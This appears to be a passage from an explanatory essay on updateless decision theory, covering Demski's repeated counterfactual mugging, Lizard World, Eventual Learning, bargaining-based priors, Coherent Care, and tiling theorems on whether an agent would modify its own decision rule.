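An updateful Alice backs down at any *p*, since the predictor has already dared and −1 is better than −10. If *p* is 0.05, an open-minded Alice crashes, although she could infer from the dare that this predictor is crazy. She has accounted for the possibility of crazy predictors without updating on having met one.

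When *p* is high, open-mindedness makes Alice worse off against normal predictors. A normal predictor knows that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and back down, so it dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues consider an alternative in which the agent refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would let others exploit it like this. They reject it because such an agent can follow a policy that is worse by its own revised prior. With *p* at 0.5, Alice would lose 4 on average under the alternative to avoid losing 1 against normal predictors. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that it gives up no expected value by the prior the agent thinks it should have had.

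They don't say how to choose that prior. A popular rule gives the new possibility some probability while keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Critics of this rule point out that discovering a new possibility can change those ratios. By contrast, de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because awareness growth consists in becoming able to make finer distinctions.

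In the example of puppies and rainbows, open-mindedness alone changes nothing, because the machine was aware of the puppy hypothesis from the start. But revising the prior could change the machine's choice. If the hypotheses are fully nosy, it switches from rainbows everywhere to puppies everywhere once the prior probability of the puppy hypothesis exceeds 10/19, or about 53%. One of the three wrote, in a comment on a later essay by Demski, that they also meant to allow revisions through "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. If seeing what humans value counted as a reason to revise the prior, the machine would in effect be updateful. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values.

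### A mugging repeated every week

Demski argues for a compromise in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), the essay in which he imagined an AI unsure which of two priors was right. He begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. After the agent pays Omega $100, Omega returns a week later with the same offer and explains that it is using the same coin flip. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

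An updateless agent pays every week, because each payment has an expected value of $4,950 by the prior, and the prior doesn't change. After a hundred weeks, the agent has given up $10,000 to benefit a world it has known from the start isn't real. Demski expects many readers to start doubting the policy by this point. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, it is 0 in every possible world, so the agent is paying to benefit a world that is mathematically impossible.

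The example didn't persuade everyone. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, wrote that its behaviour in the repeated mugging seemed fine to him. Another commenter would pay on every coin flip but leaned towards never paying on the digit of pi. A third pointed out that the story is equivalent to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example conveys the intuition only to people who already have it, and relied more on his other example.

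### Lizard World

Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of waking up on Earth and a 50% chance of waking up in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and give a large reward to any agent whose policy follows updateful decision theory everywhere else. The agent wakes up on Earth, and Omega asks it for $100.

If *q* is the prior probability of Lizard World and *R* is the lizards' reward, an updateless agent that expects one mugging on Earth refuses to pay when

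$$qR>(1-q)\times 4{,}950$$

If *q* is one half, any reward above $4,950 is enough, but if *q* is one in a million, the reward must be about $5 billion. This holds even though the agent can see it is on Earth. The case resembles No-mega, the being who rewards agents for refusing Omega, except that the lizards reward a whole way of making decisions, so they can influence every choice the agent makes.

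Demski takes the example to show that UDT "solves" the counterfactual mugging only if its prior contains nothing else that matters to the decision. Decision theorists usually ensure this by giving the agent a prior that matches the problem. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior, which will also include many strange worlds.

Dai objected that this problem isn't specific to UDT. A Bayesian who updates might also start with a high probability that God will reward people after death for never eating apples, and so avoid apples for life. In both cases, the remedy is a reasonable prior. Demski replied that evidence can lower the probability an updateful agent gives to a strange hypothesis, and that people can correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. UDT still gives Lizard World its original weight after either kind of correction.

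I don't think the first of these tools helps with Dai's example. If God intervenes only after death, we observe the same things in this life as we would if there were no God, so evidence from this life leaves the odds unchanged. But Demski is right that UDT has an additional problem. An updateful agent on Earth can dismiss Lizard World by looking around, whereas an updateless agent has to consider both God and Lizard World.

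Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior would also contain worlds that punish what the lizards reward. Only the difference between the rewards and the punishments matters, and it might be small. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected that in many situations a UDT agent with a broad prior would act more on other possible worlds than on what it knew about its own.

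### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two conditions that an agent might have to meet to learn. Let *P*₀ be the agent's original prior and *P*ₙ be *P*₀ conditioned on everything the agent observes up to time *n*.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every *n*, there is a time after which all its decisions maximize expected utility under *P*ₙ. The agent must therefore eventually act as ordinary UDT would with *P*₀ and with each of the updated priors. In the repeated mugging, no agent can do this. If *P*₁ already includes the result of the flip, paying every week maximizes expected utility under *P*₀, but never paying maximizes it under *P*₁. The condition can hold only if the prior limits how much one possible world can depend on the agent's behaviour in another.

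*Eventual Learning* is a change to the decision theory instead. At time *t*, the agent uses UDT with a prior that it has updated on its observations up to some time *f*(*t*):

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi E_{P_{f(t)}}[U\mid\pi],\qquad f(t)\to\infty$$

The agent eventually updates on every fact, but perhaps after a long delay. For example, it might always use the probabilities it held a year earlier. If Omega keeps using the same coin flip, this agent pays for 52 weeks and then stops, because the result is now part of its prior. If Omega flips a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because the newest result is never a year old. Demski wants this combination, since he hopes that an agent will learn to pay when the coins are independent. The agent on Earth would likewise stop obeying the lizards after a year.

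The length of the delay is arbitrary, which is an obvious weakness. Demski offers Eventual Learning to show that the usual applications of UDT depend on learning, which UDT may not be able to do. He doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a true requirement of rationality. When he wrote, it was an open problem whether ordinary UDT can satisfy Learning-UDT with a rich prior, although he thought Diffractor had made some progress.

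In the essay, an imaginary critic objects that a prior is subjective, so an agent must trust its own. Demski answers that Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and can think the same about her own future beliefs. The critic replies that Alice can treat those beliefs as evidence and condition on them once she learns them, without changing her prior. But her prior would then have to represent every set of beliefs Bob might have, and it may not have room for them all if his mind is as large as hers.

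Demski therefore thinks that people are still working out which prior to use, and that they should update as they learn more about this. On a LessWrong page last edited in May 2026, he defines *Open-Minded Updatelessness* broadly, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Five muggings and $500

The 2024 essay also contains an early version of the bargaining idea. Suppose Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same coin flip, and the agent has $500 whichever way the coin lands. Demski treats heads and tails as two parties and maximizes the product of their final wealth, which is Nash's rule with a baseline of $0 for each.

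| Number of payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is largest when the agent pays twice, because each payment takes a larger share of what the tails side has left. An ordinary updateless agent pays all five times, because each payment adds the same amount to its prior expected wealth. If Omega instead made a single offer of $50,000 for the full $500, an agent maximizing the product would refuse unless it could use a lottery.

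With lotteries, the best policy makes about 2.5 payments on average and gives up 49.5% of the tails side's wealth. That percentage doesn't depend on starting wealth, as long as Omega makes enough offers. The corresponding fair prior gives tails 100 times the weight of heads, although the two are equally likely.

This result depends on the baseline of $0. Under the updateful baseline Demski adopted in *Geometric UDT*, any payment would leave the tails side with less than its $500, so the agent would never pay. Demski acknowledges that the tails side has no reason to accept a deal in which it only loses, and suggests that occasional payments might be part of a larger bargain.

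The baseline matters even more in Lizard World. Demski hoped that bargaining would justify mostly ignoring the lizards, because worlds that try to control behaviour elsewhere are "too greedy". Suppose the two parties are Earth and Lizard World, and the agent can draw lots in advance to decide whether to be a payer or a refuser.

With a baseline of zero and the version of Nash's rule that uses probabilities as exponents, the agent becomes a refuser with probability *q*, the prior probability of Lizard World. The size of the reward no longer matters, so if *q* is one in a thousand, the agent pays Omega 99.9% of the time. An updateful baseline protects the puppy hypothesis, but it also starts Lizard World with its full reward, because the baseline policy is exactly what the lizards want. The agent can't do anything that would reduce this reward, so it never pays Omega, however improbable Lizard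 World is.

### Dividing worlds by what the agent might care about

Demski returned to the question in *Coherent Care*, an essay he wrote after *Geometric UDT*. He starts by observing that the parts of an agent normally work together. An animal's teeth suit its food, for example, and its heart doesn't compete with its lungs. Good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other, and one sign of such a conflict is that a different policy would be a Pareto improvement.

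To say who must benefit from a Pareto improvement, he divides the possible worlds into parts according to what the agent might care about. The agent's policy must be Pareto-optimal across the parts, with each part's value being an average over the worlds in it. If all the worlds are in one part, this is ordinary UDT. If the division is fine enough, Demski says, the correct behaviour is completely updateful. (The essay also says "updateful" where it describes an agent with no moral uncertainty, but this looks like a slip, because its conclusion gives "updateless" for that case.)

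An intermediate division could give the behaviour described at the start of this section. Suppose one part contains the worlds where humans value puppies, the other contains the worlds where they value rainbows, and Omega's coin is independent of what humans value. Each part then includes both results of the flip, and paying is worth $4,950 on average in each. Refusing would be a Pareto loss, so the agent pays. But Pareto optimality doesn't require the agent to switch from making what humans value to making rainbows everywhere, because that would be a loss for the puppy part.

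Demski also lets an agent care about how the coin landed. If the agent wants utility only in the real world, heads and tails are separate parts. Neither paying nor refusing is then a Pareto improvement on the other, because the tails part gets nothing back for its $100. Demski's rule therefore allows the agent to do either. To require the agent to refuse, he would have to add something like the updateful baseline of Geometric UDT.

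Even the finest division, in which every possible world is its own part, doesn't always permit updateful behaviour. In the symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and the agent gets $9,900 in both cases if it pays but nothing if it refuses. Refusing is therefore a Pareto loss even under the finest division, so "completely updateful" is too strong a description of an agent that divides worlds this way.

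A fine division can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose Omega uses 20 independent coins, and each possible sequence of results is a separate part. An agent that always pays gains $99,000 on average and at least $8,100 if any coin lands heads. It loses $2,000 if all 20 coins land tails, which has a probability of about one in a million. Refusing every time is still Pareto-optimal because of that one sequence. If we add a baseline of refusal, the agent can never pay, since any policy that sometimes pays leaves some sequence with only losses. This conflicts with Demski's earlier wish for an agent that learns to pay when the coins are independent.

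*Coherent Care* therefore replaces the question of which facts to update on with the question of which facts the agent cares about. This seems to me an improvement for values, where the division is fairly natural. It helps less with coins, because two people can describe the same preferences about money and disagree about whether a coin flip is one of the things they care about. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out the picture and isn't certain of the details.

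### Whether any rule can identify safe updates

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on versions of UDT for agents with limited computing power, doubted that a general solution exists. An agent that updates on a fact may let others exploit it by controlling what it learns, but one that doesn't update may be stuck with a bad policy forever. Soto argued that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe, because any update might leave the agent worse off, depending on its environment. This includes updates about which prior the agent endorses, since others could react to that too.

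Demski replied that an agent could pay in some of the repeated muggings and refuse in others, and so get part of the benefit of each method. Soto answered that this doesn't remove the conflict, because in each decision the agent must still either use the information or ignore it. Demski saw no contradiction between these two claims. The two disagree instead about what to study next. Soto would study which sources of information are likely to be safe in the particular environment humans live in. Demski prefers to find assumptions under which an agent behaves well, then try to make them more realistic.

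*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a variation on the mugging that supports Soto's point that safety depends on the environment. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice flips before the real one. If the real flip lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, depending on what the agent would have done on heads.

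If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice flips, the agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias and pay when the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%. But Omega might average over all the practice flips the agent could have seen, and pay the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of handing over $10. Then the agent should always pay, even if the practice flips suggest that heads is 95% likely.

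Using the same evidence is safe with one Omega and harmful with the other. UDT handles both cases correctly without a special rule about which facts to update on, but only because its prior describes Omega accurately. This is little help to an agent whose prior is inaccurate. Demski and colleagues note that an agent with limited computing power begins with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics, and they have no complete account of how it should avoid being bound by those beliefs.

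### Would the agent keep its own decision rule?

The critic in Demski's 2024 essay has another objection to updating on selected facts: an agent that changes the prior it acts on can always have a reason to prevent the change. For example, in the first week of the repeated mugging, the agent that uses its probabilities from a year ago expects every future payment to be worth $4,950, but it can foresee that it will stop paying after 52 weeks. It would therefore like to modify itself to keep paying. A year later, it would want to undo the modification.

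Demski answered that nobody had proved that UDT avoids this problem either. Seven months later, he and his colleagues published sketches of such proofs in *Understanding Trust*. In the paper, a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it over time.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, and not on whether the agent modified itself to produce it. An environment can punish an agent for walking east, for example, but not for being written in a particular programming language. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

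The proof is short, and the paper describes it as unsatisfying. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses all its actions in a single calculation, so an earlier version of the agent never has to trust a later one whose choices it can't foresee. But a real agent can't calculate all its future actions in advance.

UDT 1.0, which chooses each action separately, is more realistic in this respect, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and anything else earns nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, and would do better by modifying itself. The second theorem shows that UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer self-modification if we assume such coordination failures don't happen. Demski and colleagues criticize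 their own result because the agent trusts itself only under a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

The third theorem allows the agent to know that it will follow UDT 1.0 later without knowing which actions it will take. It requires several assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't trigger further modifications.
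- Forcing a response through self-modification is worth as much as being an agent that gives that response anyway.
- The agent is certain that the best response to one observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
- The agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available, even though it doesn't know which option that is.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The limit on self-modification is also severe, but they think it could be relaxed.

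A commenter on the 2024 essay had already questioned the assumption about forced responses for an updateless agent that uses evidential decision theory. A later decision may be correlated with different things than an earlier one. For example, a human might decide whether to program a machine to take a certain action, and the machine might make its own decision a thousand years later with vastly more computing power. The human's choice is mainly evidence about what other humans and evolved species do, while the machine's is mainly evidence about what other very advanced machines do.

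Suppose the action loses 1 unit of value, and a distant machine might do something in return worth 3. If the later machine's choice raises the probability of that by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit is 1.5, so the later machine takes the action. If the human's decision to program it raises the probability by only 10 points, the expected benefit from the human's point of view is 0.3. The human would then prefer a machine that doesn't take the action, even though both reason correctly from the same prior.

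Demski replied that every result of this kind needs assumptions, and that one should be that the environment responds to what an agent does and not to the process that led to it. The commenter agreed that this assumption would remove the counterexample, but doubted that it usually holds in practice. Demski accepted that a more general theory than UDT might be needed. In his view, the theorems test whether a decision theory behaves sensibly in easy cases.

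None of the theorems requires the agent's prior to be accurate. Their assumptions are about what the agent expects according to its own prior, and a prior that gives Lizard World a high probability can still satisfy the first theorem's assumption. If an updateless agent refuses Omega because of the lizards, and expects them to reward its behaviour however it came about, then by the first theorem it doesn't prefer to modify itself. Demski had made a similar point when his imaginary critic insisted that UDT departs from the best action in the actual world only when it has a good reason. He answered that a reason drawn from the prior is good only if the prior itself is good.
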